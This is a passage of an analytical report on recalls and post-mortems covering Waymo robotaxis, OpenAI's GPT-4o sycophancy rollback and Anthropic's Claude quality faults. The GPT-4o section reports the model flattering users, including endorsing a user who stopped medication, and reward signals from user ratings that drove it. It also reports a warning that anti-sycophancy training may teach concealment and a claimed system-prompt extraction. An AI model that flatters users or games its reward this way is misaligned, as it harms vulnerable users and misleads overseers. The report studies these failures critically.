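NHTSA closed its first evaluation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, on 6 November 2026. A recall query examines whether an existing remedy was adequate. In this one, NHTSA will also look for the causes of the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The query covers 2,895 vehicles, compared with 3,067 driving systems in the recall. Those vehicles make up nearly three-quarters of Waymo's fleet, according to EcoloAuto (*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées aux autobus scolaires*).

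NHTSA stated that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) examined the filing and found that NHTSA had kept the total confidential. The public numbers count different things. A violation here is a pass that a school district judged illegal, usually from bus video, and a citation is a ticket or formal notice to Waymo. NHTSA's information request defined an incident more broadly, as any alleged pass that Waymo knew of, including passes of a bus that was only preparing to load.

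| Number | What it counts | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Citations that Waymo links to the recalled fault | 25 September to 14 November 2025 | NHTSA recall report |
| 6 | Passes reported by Atlanta's public schools | May to 11 November 2025 | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) |
| 19 | Violations in Austin | Start of school year to 20 November 2025 | Austin ISD |
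| 24 | Violations in Austin | Start of school year to mid-January 2026 | Ekbatani |
| 25 | Tickets from Austin ISD | August 2025 to early March 2026 | The Texas Tribune |
| 8 | Austin citations listed in the recall query | Not given | Bot Mutiny |

In the school districts' figures, most passes happened before or during the rollout. NHTSA found that most happened afterward, so it must have counted incidents missing from those figures, perhaps from Waymo's own data or from cities whose buses have no cameras.

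The repair may have helped even though most of the incidents came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks before the rollout ended, and much more time has passed since. If NHTSA had counted 40 incidents in those nine weeks and 60 in the next 30 school weeks, most would have followed the repair even though the weekly rate had fallen by more than half. To judge the repair, NHTSA needs the number of encounters in each period and the cause of each later pass.

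Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). The lack of citations would be strong evidence of improvement in Austin, where all 519 school buses carry cameras and 20 school weeks at the autumn 2025 rate would have brought about 30 violations. Elsewhere, it may only mean that nobody was recording. It is also hard to credit the November update for any improvement, because every car already had it when Austin recorded its winter violations. A later change may have helped more, but Waymo's statement did not identify one. If NHTSA finds the November remedy inadequate, it can press for a new or wider recall.

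## Waymo and freeway construction zones: paused, released and restricted again

Waymo kept its cars in service while it fixed their behaviour around school buses. When they began driving into closed freeway construction zones, it paused freeway rides before updating the software. The cars entered such zones 13 times in April and May 2026, and Waymo began returning them to freeways on 25 June. Between 1 October and 9 November, they entered closed freeway lanes 11 more times. On 11 November, California barred them from its freeways, and Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere else.

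### Ramp signs in Phoenix, cones in the Bay Area

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account of the spring events. One car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix and into planned construction zones. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the events on 20 April. The committee restricted freeway driving until the company had put "operational mitigations" in place, including better awareness of freeway closures.

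On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active construction lanes. Waymo's chronology does not make clear whether the April restriction had ended by then or had never covered the Bay Area. A company that knows in advance about a closed ramp can route its cars around it, but a car already travelling beside a closed lane also has to recognise the cones and stay on its own side of them.

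A passenger, Elliot Slade, described one of the May events in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Slade and his fiancée were riding from San Mateo to San Francisco. Their car sped up when it reached a merge with construction signs and flashing lights, and police chased it before it left the highway for a residential neighbourhood. Waymo gave Slade three free rides, each worth up to $40.

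The committee met on 19 May and restricted freeway driving again, this time until Waymo had identified and addressed the root causes. The company paused freeway rides in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reported that Waymo gave no details of the construction-zone events at the time. The details came out with the recall in June. Even then, the count of 13 events was a minimum, because the committee had considered "these and other events".

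### One recall report, before and after the remedy

A manufacturer can file a recall report before it has a remedy, but must amend the report later. Waymo's Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall on 8 June. NHTSA's acknowledgment letter, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), dates the company's report to 12 June. The two public versions of the report were submitted on 17 June and 2 July.

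Both versions cover the 3,871 vehicles that have Waymo's fifth-generation driving system and can drive on freeways without a human driver. The June version describes the remedy in general terms, as extra operating procedures and software improvements to avoid entering construction zones and detect when a car is inside one. Waymo promised to update the report once it had deployed a remedy.

The amended report that NHTSA received on 2 July is more specific. The new software recognises freeway construction zones better, prioritises them more appropriately over other freeway hazards, and slows the car when it detects that the car may be in one. It also responds better to emergency vehicles in these zones. Outside the software, Waymo changed how it identifies planned construction zones and made its remote staff better able to help a car that had entered one. Slowing the car and helping it remotely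 limit the danger if it fails to stay out of a zone.

The account of the fault did not change between the two versions. Waymo blamed the entries on software that put avoiding other hazards ahead of staying out of the zone, failed to recognise the zone, or did both. Engineers need to change the software's priorities if it detects the cones but steers between them to avoid something else, and improve its recognition if it does not recognise the cones as a closure. Waymo did not specify which fault caused each of the 18 May entries, and the field for the cause is blank in both versions.

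Waymo may have known much more than it wrote, since it had made identifying the root causes a condition of returning to freeways. Its school bus recall, by contrast, had traced a fault to a particular software release and explained the mechanism. The July report on construction zones also describes no tests of the repaired software. Outsiders can therefore see what Waymo changed before returning, but not what evidence it had that the changes worked.

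Waymo began installing the update on 16 June, but the version of the report it submitted the next day still described the remedy as a future task. That text may have been carried over from the 12 June report. Waymo began to resume freeway operations on 25 June, and every vehicle capable of driverless operation had the update by 29 June. The report does not mention a rule keeping cars without the update off the freeways during those four days, though such a rule would have made sense.

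Press accounts put the return later. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) appeared on 29 July, and Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) also dates the return to July. Both dates can be right, because "freeway operations" could include driverless trips without paying passengers, or trips in only some cities, while news outlets were probably reporting when the public could ride on freeways again. Waymo's report does not describe a staged re-release, but one would explain the gap of almost five weeks.

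### What a clean record would have proved

Waymo returned to freeways nine days after the first updates. Suppose its cars had instead driven on freeways as usual during those nine days, and none had entered a closed zone. That would have been good evidence of a repair only if unrepaired cars were unlikely to go nine days without entering one.

The 13 spring entries happened on 11 April, 19 April and 18 May, which makes three clusters in 38 days, counting both the first and last dates. If clusters arrive at random at a constant rate, the calculation used for the warehouse robots applies again, with a rate of 3/38, or 0.079 a day. The chance of nine clean days is then e^(−9 × 0.079), or about 49%, so nine clean days would have been weak evidence that the rate had fallen. The chance of a clean run drops to 5% after about 38 days.

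The calculation counts clusters because the entries within each cluster were not independent. The five cars on 19 April were in the same city, ran the same software and failed in the same way, perhaps at the same closure. Treating all 13 entries as independent would put the chance of nine clean days at 5%, and an engineer who made that mistake would conclude that the repair had probably worked.

A window that starts with the first event and ends with the last tends to exaggerate the rate because it leaves out the quiet periods on either side. One correction is to start the window after the first cluster, which leaves two clusters in 37 days. Another is to start it in November 2025, when Waymo began running robotaxis on California freeways, which gives three clusters in about 180 days if there were no earlier ones.

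The last column below shows the same calculation for the 98 days from 25 June to 30 September. The entries in Waymo's November recall begin on 1 October, so this period may actually have been free of incidents.

| Assumed rate with no repair | Chance of 9 clean days | Clean days needed to reach 5% | Chance of 98 clean days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 clusters in 38 days | 49% | 38 | 0.04% |
| 2 clusters in 37 days | 61% | 55 | 0.5% |
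| 3 clusters in 180 days | 86% | 180 | 20% |

If either of the first two rates is right, Waymo could reasonably have concluded on 1 October that the update had made a large difference. If the third is right, a fleet without the update would have had a one-in-five chance of such a summer. Three clusters are too few to determine which rate is right.

All these figures assume that the cars met closed zones equally often throughout, which is almost certainly false. Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, so the 38-day rate is too low for ordinary driving. If Waymo resumed freeway driving gradually in the summer, the 98 days included less of it than 98 ordinary days would. The service then grew. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved an updated passenger safety plan on 14 August, in connection with a larger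 service area and a new vehicle called the Ojai. By November, Waymo also offered freeway rides in Austin, which was not among the four markets it had paused in May.

Closures encountered would be a much better denominator than days, because driving on an open freeway provides no evidence about how a car handles cones. Suppose the old software entered one in every 50 closures it met. An unrepaired fleet would then have about a 5% chance of meeting 150 closures without entering any. A fleet that met 30 closures a night would reach 150 in five nights, while one that met two a night would need 75 nights. Engineers could also count each type of closure separately, so that hundreds of successes at signed ramps did not hide a weakness at coned-off lanes.

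Neither version of the June recall includes a count of the closures that Waymo's cars encountered. The cars' own records would not be enough to produce one, because software that fails to recognise a closure will not record it. Waymo would have to compare its cars' routes with road agencies' records of closures and review video to find unplanned ones.

### Eleven entries in 40 days

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the new filing lists eight closed-lane events between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The daily rate, 11 entries in 40 days, was close to the spring's 13 in 38. Because the service had grown, the rate per closure may have fallen, so the June repair could have helped without being good enough.

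Three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on 5 November. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them. Rivers writes that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, adds that an officer swerved in front of the car to slow it down. Video of the encounter spread widely.

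The traffic break exposed a possible gap in the June remedy. Waymo had reported improving how its cars respond to emergency vehicles when the software detects a possible construction zone. If the software did not classify that stretch of Interstate 280 as one, the improvement would not have applied.

Other autumn events resembled those of the spring. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's account of the filing, attributes the first eight events to cars failing to correctly recognise lanes closed by cones, patrol vehicles or construction vehicles. The three cars on 9 November entered a construction area that workers had marked with cones. Cones had also marked the closed lanes on 18 May, so an unfamiliar kind of closure cannot explain every recurrence.

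On 6 November, Waymo had already restricted the conditions in which its cars could operate, to make them less likely to enter closed freeway lanes. After the three entries on 9 November, it added further limits on 10 and 11 November.

On 11 November, five days after NHTSA opened its query into the school bus repair, California's DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on any freeway in the state. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the restriction applies to both Waymo's deployment and driverless-testing permits. The department cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" from repeated entries into construction zones where people and equipment were present. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the department stressed that the November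 events had followed an earlier restriction and corrective actions.

Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that Waymo's nationwide suspension began the same day. California's order became public only on 17 November.

Waymo filed recall 26E086 on 19 November. It covers 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems, apparently the whole driverless fleet. The company described the problem more broadly than in June, as entering and continuing to drive in a closed freeway lane. This is a better description of the danger, because patrol cars can close a lane without any construction nearby. The interim remedy, which keeps the cars off freeways, had reached every affected vehicle by 11 November.

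Waymo filed another recall that day for a fault it had already repaired. In May, one of its cars stopped correctly for a police officer directing traffic at a junction. Passing vehicles then hid the officer, and when the way ahead looked clear, the car drove on and hit another vehicle. Waymo found that its software did not reliably keep obeying the signal once the officer was out of sight. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the company completed the update on 6 November. Engineers can test that repair by hiding an officer behind traffic and checking that the car stays stopped. No single test can do the same for the closed-lane fault, because closures take many more forms.

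### Interim restrictions that failed

Waymo's flood recall, 26E026, is a second example of a narrow restriction that did not end the problem. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, then slowed down and drove on. The fault was therefore in the car's response to the water rather than its detection of it.

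Waymo restricted its cars the same day. It used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. All 3,791 affected vehicles received the limits, but they would still slow without stopping when their software detected deep water on such roads. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets, so the limits had evidently not kept all of them away from the water. NHTSA did not treat the interim limits as a complete remedy and told Waymo to describe the final remedy in an amended report.

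| Introduced | Restriction | What it relied on | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April | No driving at times and places with a high flood risk | Predicting where water would collect | Waymo paused service in two states in May after cars entered flooded streets |
| April | Limited freeway driving until Waymo improved its handling of closures | Knowing which ramps and lanes were closed | Seven entries on 18 May |
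| 19 May | Freeway rides paused | Knowing which roads were freeways | Waymo reported no entries until after it returned |
| 6 November | Operating conditions changed to avoid closed lanes | Apparently, knowing which lanes were closed | Three entries on 9 November |
| 11 November | No driverless freeway driving | Knowing which roads were freeways | No entries reported by 30 November |

The restrictions that held were based on the locations of freeways, which are fixed and easy to check on a map. Floods and lane closures can appear within minutes, so a restriction based on their location works only if someone supplies correct information in time. Without it, the car has to rely on the same software whose failure made the restriction necessary.

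Broad restrictions lose Waymo more business than narrow ones. WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) quotes Koopman as telling The New York Times that robotaxis need freeways to reach airports, which account for a large share of the business Waymo could win. Waymo therefore had a reason to try narrower limits on 6 November, but it had already tried them in April, and they had failed within a month. If Waymo had paused all freeway rides after the three cars' entries on 5 November, it would have prevented the three entries on 9 November. It would have lost only a few more days of freeway rides, because it had to stop them on 11 November anyway.

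### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's main reply is that none of the closed-lane events caused a collision or injury. In statements quoted by Potter, it called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said it "took public feedback seriously" while working on fixes. After filing the November recalls, it described them as "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach", according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*.

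As with the school bus passes, the sample is too small to prove much. Even if all 24 entries were independent, the record would be compatible with a collision risk of nearly 12% per entry, and the clustering makes the evidence weaker still. Workers on foot have little protection from a car travelling at freeway speed, so even a much lower risk could be unacceptable.

The company also points to its overall record. It reports 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers over the miles its cars have driven without anyone at the wheel. An independent analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. Waymo's accidents in Los Angeles tripled in a year, but the company had also put more cars on the road.

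Crash totals without mileage can be just as misleading in the other direction. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) counted Waymo vehicles in 536 (94%) of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes reported in California in 2026, as of 19 November. But Waymo also runs by far the largest robotaxi service, with more than 1,000 cars in Los Angeles alone, so its share of crashes could reflect how much its cars drive rather than how dangerous they are.

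A strong overall record is a reason to let the cars continue on city streets, where the freeway fault does not arise, but a poor reason to let them drive past freeway construction. Most miles involve no closed lanes, so even a serious fault in handling them would have little effect on the average. California acted consistently with this distinction when it removed the cars from freeways and left the rest of the service running. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, similarly said that autonomous vehicles are safer than human drivers but often fail to understand context. Koopman welcomed the restriction as "more of a firm hand than we've seen before".

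### What California requires before freeways reopen

The DMV will keep the restriction until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problems that led to the restriction. Waymo must provide evidence that its driverless cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway hazards. The DMV will then review the corrections and decide whether freeway driving can resume. These requirements are broader than the June recall, which concerned construction zones, and would cover an event like the traffic break on Interstate 280.

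The announced terms do not set a required number of incident-free miles or closures, so the department will have to judge how much evidence is enough. It has good reason not to rely on a few weeks without incidents, because Waymo returned in June with updated software and apparently had none over the summer before the autumn entries.

Supervised driving could supply some of the missing evidence. Waymo says it is still testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel, though Engadget reports that this testing is outside California. Supervised driving revealed little about Cruise's repair because the repaired function acted only after a collision, but Waymo's cars can encounter closed lanes every night. Each time a specialist has to stop a car from entering one, engineers learn of a failure without exposing a road crew to its full consequences. They would also need to record every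 closure the cars passed correctly.

On 30 November 2026, Waymo was still working on a final remedy for recall 26E086, and its driverless cars remained off freeways nationwide. Neither the company nor the DMV had announced a return to freeways by early December.

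## OpenAI's GPT-4o rollback: when the fault is a change in behaviour

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. The chatbot kept running normally, but it began to flatter its users and agree with almost anything they said. It told one person that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) records a more dangerous exchange, in which ChatGPT praised a user for "speaking your truth" after the user reported giving up medication and hearing radio signals through the walls.

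Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, meaning replies that aim for a user's approval at the expense of accuracy or the user's own interests. OpenAI acknowledged that the updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, which raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. Unlike a robotaxi passing a stopped school bus, sycophancy is a matter of degree, and a warm reply is often the right one. This made the fault hard to catch before release and made it hard to confirm afterwards that it was fixed.

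The rollout had begun on Thursday 24 April. Staff watched user feedback over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April they began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### How reward signals shape a model

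OpenAI described its training process in its second post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Engineers start with a base model, which has learned to predict text but not to act as an assistant, and train it on good example answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. Engineers decide how much each signal counts.

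An example with invented numbers shows why those weights matter. Suppose someone asks about a bad business plan. The main reward signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while a signal based on user ratings gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If user ratings carry 15% of the weight, the frank answer scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.56. At 45%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.68 to 0.62. Three changes that each moved 15% of the weight from the main signal to user ratings could pass separate tests but make the model flatter users when combined.

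### What OpenAI blamed, and how firmly

The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings probably made the shift larger, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. The diagnosis in Waymo's school bus recall was also a bad combination of parts that had seemed to work separately.

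OpenAI called this an "early assessment" and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so generally. To establish the cause, engineers could retrain the model with different changes left out and measure the sycophancy of each version. Bisection would be unreliable because it assumes that a single change introduced the fault. Even three changes can be combined in eight ways, and each combination needs its own training run. OpenAI did not report any such experiment, so its explanation is plausible but unproven.

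The system prompt may also have contributed. Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, as saying that the update launched with a system message that "had unintended behavior effects". *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the rollback. The earlier prompt instructed the model to match the user's "vibe", and the later one instructed it to avoid "sycophantic flattery". OpenAI's second post-mortem mentions the system prompt only as part of the response to the incident. If the original prompt contributed, Sunday night's change removed part of the fault and masked the rest.

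### Why the numbers outweighed the testers

Before a launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to fixed sets of questions on skills such as mathematics, coding and chat. Its safety evaluations could block a release, but they dealt mostly with malicious users. Experienced staff also talked with the model in what the company called "vibe checks". In A/B tests, a small number of users tried the new model, and OpenAI compared their ratings and usage with those for the existing model.

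The April update looked good in offline evaluations and A/B tests, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, give a more detailed account, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Staff called the winning candidate HH. In the A/B test, users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

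OpenAI, however, wrote in its post-mortem that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never reached the formal review. But if the people who approved the launch knew about the discussion, they overruled a correct description of the fault, which is worse than overruling a vague feeling.

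The favourable numbers came from real users, and OpenAI's rules did not treat a tester's unease as grounds to block a launch. But OpenAI had relied partly on thumbs-up ratings both to train the update and to judge it. An A/B test that measures approval cannot detect flattery, because a more helpful model and a more flattering one could both have scored well.

Averages can also hide rare harm. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A trial with 10,000 users would include about seven such people, and they might well give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that endorsed their beliefs.

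A company can't cancel a release every time a tester feels uneasy, because many such worries prove unfounded. But users already had a working version of GPT-4o, so a short delay would have done little harm. During that delay, staff could have written prompts that invite flattery and compared the old and new models' answers. Suitable methods already existed. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. OpenAI conceded that launching was "the wrong call". Simon Willison, a software developer who follows AI behaviour, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule testers' vibe checks.

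### Two explanations in one week

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the behaviour to too much focus on "short-term feedback". It didn't identify the new reward signal, describe the tests before launch or mention the testers' doubts. The remedies were just as general: better training techniques and system prompts, more guardrails for honesty, more user testing before release, and broader evaluations. Willison called the post "relatively thin".

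The second post-mortem, published on 2 May, explained the training process, the review, the launch decision and the timeline. Willison compared it to a good post-mortem of a service outage. Other developers could use it to check their own release tests for the same blind spot, which they couldn't do with the first explanation. OpenAI needed time to diagnose the training fault, but it already knew about the testers' doubts when it published the first explanation.

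Even the fuller account left out facts that an outsider would need to judge the fixes. In July 2025, Georgetown Law was still asking who had approved the update, what score a model needed for release, and what tests had shown that the fixes worked. OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of them and had not arranged independent verification.

### The promises and the record since

In the second post-mortem, OpenAI promised to:

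- treat behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality, as grounds to block a launch, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good
- add sycophancy tests to the release process, and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests
- give spot checks and interactive testing more weight
- let volunteers try some models in an "alpha" phase before launch
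- test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The promise to measure sycophancy has the best evidence behind it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports sycophancy scores on prompts that resemble real conversations, where lower is better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, and gpt-5-main, which replaced it as the default, scored 0.052. In early tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

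OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so later scores could improve more than the behaviour did. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had warned in Goldman's article that training against sycophancy might instead teach a model "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". But some outside evidence supports a real improvement. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health issues, though it could not pick up harmful patterns over long conversations.

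OpenAI took longer to add tests for emotional reliance, which came in an October 2025 addendum to the system card, after work with more than 170 mental health experts. In at least one case, the company has also kept its promise to document smaller updates, with *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for an August 2026 update to ChatGPT's everyday models.

It is much harder to check whether OpenAI now blocks launches over behaviour, because a launch stopped in private may leave no public trace. One later incident suggests that a tester's warning does not always stop a launch. In 2026, OpenAI traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins to a reward signal that favoured such words. Employees noticed the habit immediately when they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, the company's coding tool. The model still launched, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often in production than GPT-5.4 had. Mentioning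 goblins is far less dangerous than praising someone for stopping medication, so launching may have been reasonable. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause and removed the reward signal.

### The version that came back

A rollback is a fast way to return a system to service because the replacement already exists and has run in public. OpenAI could start the rollback before it had diagnosed the fault. It knew the complaints had followed the update, which was good evidence that the previous version was less sycophantic. But the previous version could still have a milder form of the same fault.

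Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored, a late March update called GG inside the company, was also sycophantic. After the April incident, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI could have gone back further, but it did not want to lose GG's gains in science, coding and mathematics. When a fault varies by degree, an operator may also find that no earlier version is entirely free of it.

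OpenAI adjusted the restored model's system prompt but later acknowledged that such changes have less effect than further training. The GPT-5 system card gives no sycophancy score for HH or GG, so outsiders cannot tell how much the rollback reduced sycophancy.

That summer, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when GPT-5 launched, then returned it to service a second time after some paying users asked for its warmth and conversational style. By then OpenAI had published the test in which GPT-4o scored nearly three times as high for sycophancy as its replacement. As in April, users' preferences outweighed evidence about behaviour, although this time the model was an option for paying customers rather than the default for everyone.

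OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that newer models offered the qualities users had missed and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It did not cite sycophancy, though The Decoder quotes Altman as saying the model "was causing some users harm". Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API. In April 2026, researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London found that GPT-4o tended to support delusional ideas, including in conversations about stopping psychiatric drugs. GPT-5.2 broke off such conversations and advised seeking help, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT помог женщине с эпилепсией тайно от врача отказаться от лекарства*.

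The lawsuits over ChatGPT also concern much more than the few days that HH was in service. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026, and that the allegations include a "sycophantic design". Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents sued after his suicide, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025, before the update. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in August 2025, more than three months after the rollback. His family alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions.

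Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, died on or about 12 February 2026, a day before OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (Black Enterprise, 2026) describes a suit in which her parents allege that GPT-4o drew up a schedule for reducing her medication and discouraged her from telling her doctors. If these claims are correct, the versions that OpenAI kept or restored were also dangerous.

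OpenAI disputes liability. In the Raine case it blamed misuse of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. It called Wan's death "incredibly heartbreaking" and said newer models are better at recognising urgent situations. An April 2026 ruling allowed two suits over the Soelberg deaths to continue side by side but did not decide whether ChatGPT had caused the deaths, as Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports.

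*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general also filed suits against the company in October. They present sycophancy as a way to manipulate users and build dependency. In June, 42 states had already issued a subpoena that demanded details about sycophancy, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. These cases could reveal the test results and approval records that OpenAI left out of both post-mortems.

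## Anthropic's post-mortems: finding several faults at once

OpenAI linked the complaints about GPT-4o to a single update and rolled it back within days. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has twice traced a decline in quality to three simultaneous faults. In August and September 2025, the faults were in the systems that run Claude. In March and April 2026, they were in Claude Code, a program that lets Claude read, edit and run a user's code. Claude stayed in service both times, and users noticed the decline weeks before Anthropic explained it.

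Engineers usually test a suspected cause by removing it and seeing whether the trouble stops. When several faults overlap, complaints continue after one is removed, so a correct repair can look like a failed one. Language models are also harder to test because they choose their words partly at random and can answer the same question well once and badly the next time. If a fault shows up in one run out of 20, an engineer needs 59 clean runs to bring the chance of having missed it below 5% (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). Bisecting 64 software changes took six tests for the warehouse robot, but could take about 350 for a fault like this.

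### Three faults in the servers

Anthropic runs Claude on three types of chip and sells access directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes what went wrong.

**Misrouted requests.** From 5 August, some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers configured for an upcoming version that could handle much longer texts. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work among its servers raised the share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message misrouted. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, but the fix did not reach all of Amazon's service until 18 September.

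**Corrupted output.** On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured its TPU servers, which use Google's AI chips. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens (words or fragments of words) that made no sense in context, so an English answer might include a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected two Opus models until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes an early Anthropic notice that matches these dates. The notice reported 56.5 hours of degraded answers from Opus 4.1 and a rollback, but Sonnet 4 had the fault for five days longer.

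**Dropped tokens.** At each step, Claude calculates a probability for every possible next token, then picks at random among the most likely. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token, and added a workaround. This happened because some operations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so they could rank different tokens first. In late August 2025, engineers fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. But the workaround had also masked a bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the top-ranked tokens. For some combinations of model and workload, that method returned completely wrong results.

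This last bug came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed it on Haiku 3.5 and suspected it on Opus 3 because of user reports. Engineers never reproduced it on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there too, which was a sensible precaution because the older code was available. They then switched to an exact method that was slightly less efficient. Anthropic did not say what share of requests either of the two TPU faults affected.

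### Why tests and privacy rules slowed the search

Before a release, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, made spot checks and deployed to a small group. It concluded that its evaluations were too noisy, and that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final answer can miss the fault.

Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions and a model working correctly passes 80% of them. Chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.8 percentage points. A routing fault that affects 0.8% of requests would lower it by only about 0.6 points, even if every misrouted request failed.

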